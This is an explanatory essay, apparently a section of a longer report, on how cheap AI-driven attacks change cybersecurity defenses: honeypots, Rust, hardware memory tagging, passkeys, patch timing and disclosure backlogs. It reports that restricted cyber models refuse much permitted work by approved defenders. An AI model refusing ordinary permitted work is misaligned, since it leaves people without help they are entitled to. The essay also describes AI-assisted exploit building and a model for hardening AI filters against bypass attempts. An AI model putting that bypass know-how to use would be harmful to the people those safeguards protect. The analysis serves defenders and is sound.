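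The best-documented failures of these programs affect legitimate users. Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates. In OpenAI's test, even GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted model for approved users, completed only 57.3 percent of the advanced requests. Anthropic warns that its approved users may still have permitted work blocked. It aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. There is less evidence on how often attackers have passed the checks. OpenAI's August announcement gives no figure, and any count could miss careful impostors.

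The checks also reduce participants' privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's program as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for access to models without the usual filters. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, which may include details of unfixed flaws. Researchers who work under a pseudonym have to identify themselves to the company to get access.

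Independent researchers who apply to Anthropic as individuals also can't get the tier that covers exploit development. Chauvin observes that software makers increasingly want a proof of concept with each report of a flaw. The Defense tier covers confirming flaws, which may be enough for many reports. But a skilled individual who needs a full exploit to convince a skeptical company is at a disadvantage compared with a large security firm.

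These restrictions are easier to justify if they keep attackers from getting strong models. Unit 42 reports that OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests from the Zhuhai attacker, and that the company disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek instead. The best open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the leading companies' models, so restricting a given ability may delay determined attackers by only about half a year. Defenders can use that time to fix flaws. As long as the leading companies keep improving their models, attackers will still lack the newest ones, even as open-weight models catch up with the older ones.

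### Making an attacker waste effort

Defenders can also try to use up an attacker's time with honeypots, which are decoy systems that look worth attacking but hold nothing of value. Earlier honeypots, including Amazon's and GreyNoise's, mainly recorded attacks. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, argue that defenders should also judge decoys by how much attacker effort they waste per unit of the defender's own resources.

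Their measure is the Deception Exchange Rate, or DER:

DER = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …) / C.

B is the effort each attacker wastes, and w is how much that attacker matters to the defender. C is the defender's total cost, including shared equipment, storage, AI computing, staff time and the risks of running a decoy. Nobody can observe an attacker's effort directly, so B is a weighted average of four visible substitutes: time spent in the decoy, number of commands, number of return visits and complexity of uploaded files. Each is divided by a maximum value, such as the longest visit, to put them on a common scale.

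The researchers built a decoy server where an intruder could log in and type commands. A conventional program answered common commands, and a language model invented plausible answers to the rest. Sending the model fewer commands, and less text with each one, cut its usage from about 13,100 tokens (short pieces of text) per session to 4,900. The computing for a session then used about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, which costs far less than a cent.

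Making the decoy convincing was harder. One model gave acceptable answers to about 97 percent of commands when tested alone, but only 57 percent inside the decoy. The conventional program had already handled the easy commands, and the model sometimes printed its own reasoning where an intruder would expect a computer's output. After the researchers added filters and instructions to prevent this, the model scored about 100 percent on a 13-command test. An automatic check decided what passed, so the result doesn't show that the decoy would fool a skilled intruder.

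Cantelli-Forti and colleagues did not measure how much attackers lost to the decoy. They give an illustrative session in which B is about 0.29 and C about 0.6, for a DER of about 0.5. Both B and C depend on the chosen scales and weights, so the DER can only be used to rank decoy designs against each other, not to conclude that the attacker lost half as much as the defender spent. They also propose, but have not tested, decoys that save the state of each attacker's session, so that someone who returns a week later finds the files they left behind.

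Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that deception slows attackers. Dykstra and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which a decoy system with artificial delays raised the average length of an attack from 243 to 688 seconds and made success less likely. Blocking attackers outright took up less of their time but reduced their success further, so a defender may have to choose between wasting an attacker's time and stopping the attack.

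### Can cheap attackers afford the waste?

The extra 445 seconds in that test would cost about $12 for a person paid $100 an hour, but may cost almost nothing for an automated attacker, which can do other work while it waits. The main objection to using deception to raise attackers' costs is that AI has made wasted effort inexpensive for them, as it has for defenders.

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues describe an attacker's expected profit as

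U = pqV − C.

Here p is the chance of reaching the target, q is the attacker's confidence that what they obtain will be genuine and useful, V is its value, and C is now the attacker's cost. In an invented example, p is 0.1, q is 0.9, V is $10,000 and C is $500, so the attacker expects to make $400. If suspected decoys halve q, the attacker expects to lose $50 and should stop. But if an agent also cuts C to $5, the attacker expects to make $445 even with q halved.

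Decoys would have to add more than $445 to the cost of that attack to make it unprofitable just by wasting the attacker's computing. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded a cost of 28 cents a task for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so at that rate the decoys would have to waste about 1,600 tasks' worth of computing.

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues are more hopeful about deterring mass attackers. They expect modest costs or doubts to discourage someone who places little value on each target, but concede that deception can't make an attack too expensive for someone who values the target highly. Their view and the objection can both be right, because deterrence depends on the ratio of wasted effort to expected gain. If an attacker expects only 50 cents from each target, wasting two 28-cent tasks would make the attack unprofitable.

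Deception can hurt attackers more when it wastes something that is still scarce. Suppose an attacker's agents break into 1,000 systems a week, but a person has to examine the promising ones and can examine only five a week. If 900 of the 1,000 are convincing decoys, that person will reach a real victim only about once every two weeks, however little the break-ins cost. Herley similarly proposes that online banks create fake accounts solely to waste thieves' effort.

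Decoys are still far too rare to have this effect across the internet. Dykstra and colleagues cite a 2019 survey that found about 19,000 honeypots in 637 of roughly 100,000 networks. Language models could make decoys easier to produce in large numbers, but attackers can also use models to detect them. And if agents learn to examine victims without human help, the attacker in the example will no longer be limited to five a week, and the 900 decoys will waste mostly computing time, which is cheap.

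## Which defenses hold when attackers have plenty of tools?

A defense doesn't rely on attackers' tools being scarce if it would still work when attackers got a free new tool after every failure. Free replacement makes R zero, which removes the last term from the earlier formula for a criminal's profit per use, g(1 − b) − m − dR. Defenders then have to block more attempts (raise b), leave less to gain (lower g) or make each attempt more expensive to run (raise m), as decoys do.

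Blocking holds against an attacker with plenty of exploits only if all the attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose each new exploit has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through a filter. The attacker is then more likely than not to succeed within 69 tries. But if the target doesn't contain the kind of flaw the exploits need, every try fails.

### Removing a kind of flaw

Many exploits rely on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Programmers who use C or C++ have to avoid these errors themselves. A memory-safe language such as Rust rejects most code that could misuse memory, and stops a running program that tries to read past the end of a list.

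Google (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76 percent to 24 percent of Android's flaws over six years as its developers moved to memory-safe languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20 percent in 2025. A share can also fall because other flaws increase, but if the number of other flaws stayed the same, the drop from 76 to 24 percent means about 90 percent fewer memory errors.

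Vander Stoep, who works on Android, estimates that its C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory flaws per million lines, compared with 0.2 for Rust. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines. Because the estimate rests on only one flaw, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one per million lines, but that would still be about 1,000 times lower than for C and C++. A bigger problem with the comparison is that people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code.

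Writing new code in Rust seems to add little work. Changes written in Rust spent about 25 percent less time in review than those in C++, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rewriting old code takes more work. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says the Firefox team can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaws.

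Memory-safe languages still allow serious flaws. Anthropic (2026) lists flaws its AI models found in open-source software, including one that let outsiders read the database of the publishing program Ghost and another that gave them administrator rights in the chat program Rocket.Chat. Both programs are written mainly in JavaScript, which is memory-safe. Attackers who can't find memory errors will look for flaws like these instead.

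### Protection in hardware

Hardware can make memory errors harder to exploit without anyone rewriting the software. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced in September 2025, assigns hidden tags to pieces of memory, and the chip blocks access when a program presents the wrong tag. An attempted exploit should then crash the program instead of taking it over. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) quotes the security company Calif as saying Apple designed the system to stop the type of flaw behind many of the most sophisticated attacks on its devices.

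In May 2026, Calif showed Apple an exploit that worked despite this protection. It combined two flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip, according to Calif's *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*. TechRadar reported that Claude Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit, which took five days.

This kind of protection only partly passes the test. It may still make many memory flaws useless to attackers, but an attacker who finds a way around it may be able to reuse the technique on the next flaw. Apple can fix the two flaws with an update, but a weakness in the chip's design could last as long as the device. Only people who buy new hardware get the protection.

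Android's memory manager made the one Rust flaw that Google found impossible to exploit. It surrounds some blocks of memory with areas that programs can't access, so a program that writes past the end of a block crashes. These crashes also helped developers notice the flaw.

Protections like these work best in layers. To get from a web page to the rest of the computer, an attacker usually needs one exploit for Firefox's page-handling code and another for its sandbox. Willison notes that Firefox's existing layers blocked many of the attacks that Mozilla's own AI tools tried. The training company PentesterLab (2026) argues that defenders have an advantage when an attack needs several exploits, because blocking any one of them stops the attack.

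The advantage of layered defenses depends on exploits for at least one layer staying scarce. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a working exploit for each of four layers, the chance of a complete chain is one in 10,000. If AI raises the chance per layer to 90 percent, the chance of a complete chain rises to about two in three.

### Logins that a fake page cannot steal

AI can produce new fake sign-in pages at almost no cost, so blocking them one at a time does little. Passkeys and physical security keys protect users even when they don't recognize a fake page. When a user registers, the device creates a secret key tied to the real site's address. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with that key. The browser checks which site the user is on, so a fake page can't get a signature that the real site will accept.

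A passkey works only on the site it was created for, so making more fake login pages doesn't help an attacker get past it. A code sent by text message offers less protection, because the user can type it into a fake page and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real site.

Attackers can still steal a session after the user has logged in, as some of the malware that Anthropic found does. They can also convince a help desk that they are employees who have lost a key, so much of the work of adopting keys is replacing lost ones safely, along with updating old programs that accept only passwords.

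### Limiting what a break-in is worth

Network separation, least privilege and backups reduce the harm from attackers who get in, whichever exploit they used.

Network separation divides an organization's computers into groups and blocks most traffic between them. An attacker who controls one computer on an open network of 1,000 can try to reach the other 999, but can directly reach only 49 if the organization splits the network into 20 separate groups of 50. However many exploits an attacker has for a payroll server, they are useless if the attacker can't send it traffic. But some groups have to communicate, and an attacker can try to use the permitted connections or exploit the equipment that separates the groups. Most of the work is in finding out which connections people need, because blocking the wrong one stops them from doing their jobs.

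Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access they need. PaperCut's software had the highest privileges on its print server by default, so attackers who exploited it controlled the whole machine. If the software had run with fewer privileges, they would have needed a second exploit to do that. AI can now build some of these second exploits for about $2,000, so a restriction that relies on flawless software gives limited protection. It is safer never to put valuable secrets, such as an administrator's password, on the print server, because then no exploit for that server can steal them from there.

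Backups let an organization restore its data however the attacker got in. If each day offline costs a company $100,000 and rebuilding its systems would take 20 days, it might pay up to $2 million to a ransomware gang that could restore them at once. If it can recover from backups in two days, it should pay no more than $200,000. The company has to keep a backup that attackers can't reach, because ransomware such as FunkSec deletes any backups it can, and it has to practice restoring its data. Backups don't help against a threat to publish stolen data.

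### Fixing flaws faster

Faster patching still works against exploits made from published fixes, even when attackers can make them easily, because those exploits fail on updated machines. It can't stop an attack on a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

In the earlier example, half of the remaining machines received an update every 14 days, so the average machine was exposed for about 20 days. If half of the remaining machines receive it every two days instead, the average falls to about three days. An attacker who can build an exploit in four hours will still find most machines open at first, but will have much less time to attack them all.

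Software makers can also release a fix sooner after its code becomes public. In the 18 Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues tested, the median gap was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes are ready at random times, this cuts the average wait for the next release from about two weeks to about three and a half days. Firefox downloads updates automatically, but they take effect only when the user restarts the browser.

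Organizations tend to move more slowly. Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of an organization's devices, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues point out that Mythos Preview could have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any device received the patch.

Organizations delay updates to test them, because a faulty update can also do damage. Suppose an update has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50,000 outage that testing would have prevented. Installing it untested costs $500 on average. If an unpatched server has a 0.01 percent chance each day of a break-in costing $500,000, waiting costs an average of $50 a day, so up to ten days of testing is worthwhile. If AI raises the daily chance to 0.1 percent, waiting costs $500 a day, and the limit falls to one day.

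AI could make this choice easier by writing and testing fixes. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security), Schneier suggests testing updates in an AI-generated copy of an organization's systems. But he is less confident that AI will fix flaws as easily as it finds them, because a fix requires a broader understanding of the program. A fix can also undo an earlier one or add a new flaw.

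In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) propose a check for the filters that protect AI systems. Defenders keep a growing collection of past attacks and harmless requests, and every update to a filter must block every attack and allow every harmless request. Without the harmless requests, a filter that blocked everything would pass. The check covers only the cases in the collection, so it can catch an update that undoes an earlier fix but may miss new mistakes.

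### Most reported flaws are still open

AI has made finding flaws much faster than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in May that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws AI had found. The May and November counts for open-source software show how far fixes lag. The May count comes from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November count comes from the dashboard itself.

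| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived. Nearly 38,000 findings had entered Anthropic's process by then, so most had not reached a maintainer. The patch count covers only released fixes, and many users may not have installed them.

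Some of these reports don't warrant a fix. Outside security firms judged 94 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found other reasons for caution. About five months into the project, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202. Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws, but anyone can check these counts against the public ledger. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) also complained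 that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to understand why.

A well-staffed project can do much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single Firefox release. Willison reports that Mozilla's security fixes from all sources rose from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

In *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), the maintainer of curl, which transfers data for a huge range of other software, describes the burden on a smaller team. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and 15 or 16 percent were vulnerabilities. The maintainers had to read more than six reports for each vulnerability they confirmed, although many of the rest described ordinary bugs. According to a survey cited by Resilient Cyber, 60 percent of open-source maintainers are unpaid, and 61 percent of those work alone.

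### Could defenders use up the flaws?

Mozilla's team hopes that defenders will eventually find nearly all the flaws. It says the software industry used to consider this unrealistic, and instead tried to make exploits so expensive that even rich attackers would hesitate to use one up. Attackers had an advantage because they could have an expert work for months to find one flaw that automated tools had missed. If AI finds everything a human expert can, that advantage disappears. The team writes that the defects are finite and that defenders can finally find them all.

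More searching by both sides could help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker is left with 100p(1 − p) usable flaws on average. That is nine when p is 10 percent, 25 when it is 50 percent, and about one when it is 99 percent. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes earlier research that reached the same general conclusion, that extra investment by both sides favors attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

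This argument needs a finite supply of flaws, fixes that outpace new mistakes, and a way to deliver those fixes to old devices.

A program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, but that number may be very large. One clue to its size is how often separate searches find the same flaws. If two teams each find 100 flaws at random and 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200. If only five are the same, it probably has about 2,000. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that another company found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Such overlap is encouraging, but it may understate the number of flaws because similar AI models tend to search the same places.

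New code keeps adding flaws. If developers add A flaws a year and each lasts L years on average before someone fixes it, a program will contain about A × L flaws at any time. With 100 new flaws a year and an average life of seven years, that is 700. Cutting the average life to one year leaves 100, but if developers also use AI to write three times as much code of the same quality, the number rises to 300. Memory-safe languages lower A, and faster searching and patching lower L.

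The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) reports that AI-generated code is putting flaws into finished software at an alarming rate. Schneier wrote in April that AI-written programs were generally full of flaws, though he expected AI to get better at writing secure code. Even Mozilla's team warns that AI could make programs too complex for people to understand. Flaws might then become harder to find as fast as the tools for finding them improved.

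Firefox is the best test so far of whether a program's flaws run out, and they had not by the autumn. Epoch AI's latest attacks with GLM-5.3 used an unknown flaw even after Mozilla had fixed hundreds. But the attacks also relied on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, so they are partly evidence of slow releases. Counts of reported flaws can't show whether flaws are running out, because they leave out those that people have found but not disclosed, as Epoch AI points out.

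Flaws may be hardest to fix in old devices. Finding every flaw in a security camera won't protect its owner if the manufacturer has gone out of business or the device can't accept updates.

Majumdar and Chavan prove a version of Mozilla's hope for AI systems, where the "flaws" are inputs that get past the safeguards. If there are N possible attacks, each open one has at least a probability ε of discovery in every round, and fixes work and last, then the chance that any attack remains after t rounds is at most

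N(1 − ε)^t.

This falls toward zero, so defenders eventually finish. But if the number of possible attacks grows without limit, for instance because the system accepts longer and longer inputs, defenders may eventually stop each particular attack and still always have others left to stop.

Broad fixes save defenders a lot of work. Suppose each round reveals one of 1,000 attacks at random. If each fix stops only the attack that revealed it, finding all the attacks takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each fix stops a whole family, finding one attack from every family takes about 29 rounds on average.

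### When to prepare for a break-in

Defenders with a limited budget have to decide how much to spend on finding flaws first and how much on recovering quickly. Majumdar and Chavan also model this choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. The defender chooses how fast to find flaws (m) and how fast to end a compromise (μ). The attacker then chooses how much effort (a) to put into searching. If r is how productive that effort is, the attacker finds the flaw first with probability

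ra / (ra + m).

The compromise then lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker gains v for each unit of time it lasts and pays c for each unit of effort. Searching isn't worthwhile if

mμ ≥ vr/c.

If AI cuts the attacker's cost to a tenth, the defender has to multiply mμ, the product of the discovery and repair rates, by ten to keep deterring the attack. The defender could do this by making both discovery and repair about 3.2 times as fast.

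The table compares a defender who can pay only for faster discovery with one who can also pay for faster repair. Total cost includes spending on defense and expected losses. The units are arbitrary, and Majumdar and Chavan chose the numbers for illustration.

| Attacker's cost, c | Compromise time, discovery only | Compromise time, both available | Total cost, discovery only | Total cost, both available |
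|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 6.57 | 4.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 5.73 | 3.71 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 | 2.58 |

When attacks are cheapest, the best plan puts all extra spending into repair and none into discovery. The chance of a compromise falls only from 79 percent to 73 percent, but each compromise ends much sooner. Spending only on discovery is hardly better than doing nothing, which would cost 6.59.

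The result depends on losses growing steadily with time. That is a reasonable assumption for an attacker who spies on a company for months or keeps its systems offline, but it is wrong for one who copies a customer database in an hour, because ending the compromise the next day doesn't undo the theft. The model also assumes that the attacker can see how well the defender has prepared, and that defenders can buy as much speed as they want at a constant price.

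### Defenses that attackers adapt to

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that spending on defense can itself encourage attackers to adapt. In his model, AI helps an attacker in two ways. It makes attacks stronger against everyone, and it makes the defender's AI tools less effective. The second benefit exists only if the defender has such tools, so it grows as the defender invests more. The chance of a breach is

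q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)].

Here q₀ is the chance without AI on either side, h is how much AI strengthens the attack, d is the defender's investment, s is how much useful information the defender's tools receive, and δ is how effective those tools are. As the attacker invests more, h rises and δ falls.

Suppose q₀ is 80 percent, and the attacker can buy AI that doubles h and halves δ. Against a defender with no AI tools, this raises the chance of a breach from 80 to 89 percent. If the defender has invested enough that δds starts at 3, it raises the chance from 50 to 76 percent. The defender is still better off than with no tools, but the attacker now gains 26 percentage points instead of nine, and so has more reason to pay for AI. The attacker's gain shrinks again if the defender invests enough, falling to about ten points when δds starts at 100.

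Defenders can attack their own systems with AI and fix what they find, but Bono doesn't expect this to cancel the effect. Attackers can change methods at once, while defenders have to avoid interrupting service or breaking other software when they make changes. The thousands of reported but unpatched flaws are consistent with that view.

The effect should be weakest for defenses that pass the free-replacement test. An attacker can adapt to a detector by changing how an attack looks, which lowers δ, but can't adapt a memory exploit to a program with no memory errors. The attacker then has to target something else, which may be another part of the same program or another organization.

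Because of that last possibility, Bono suggests that organizations may spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing information. If attackers choose the most profitable target, one company's extra protection partly diverts them to other companies. Information about an attack helps everyone who receives it, but the organization that shares it gets only a small part of the benefit. Bono's formal model has a single defender, so this economic argument about many defenders is not derived from it.

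### Those who relied on attackers being busy

Small organizations and owners of old devices are likely to receive many of the redirected attacks. Murphy and Stone call organizations that run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install updates "trailing-edge organizations". Many of them have spent little on security because they expected, often reasonably, that attackers would ignore them. Once AI makes attacking them cost less than it brings in, they become profitable targets even if they have changed nothing.

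Many businesses are poorly prepared for attackers who have plenty of tools. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Companies tend to increase their security spending sharply only after an attack. They also don't pay for all of the harm, since much of it falls on customers when their personal data leaks.

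Such organizations can get some protection by using services that a large company maintains. A school that replaces its own print server with a hosted service no longer has to install that server's updates, although it now depends on the provider's security. It still has to protect its accounts and set up the service properly, and moving away from old software takes money and staff time.

Industrial equipment and medical devices are harder to protect. Xiao and colleagues note that many can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods or only by the manufacturer, and some have to run without interruption. Until a hospital can replace an old scanner, its best option may be to block all the scanner's network traffic except with the one or two computers it needs. An attacker with an exploit for the scanner would first have to take over one of those computers.
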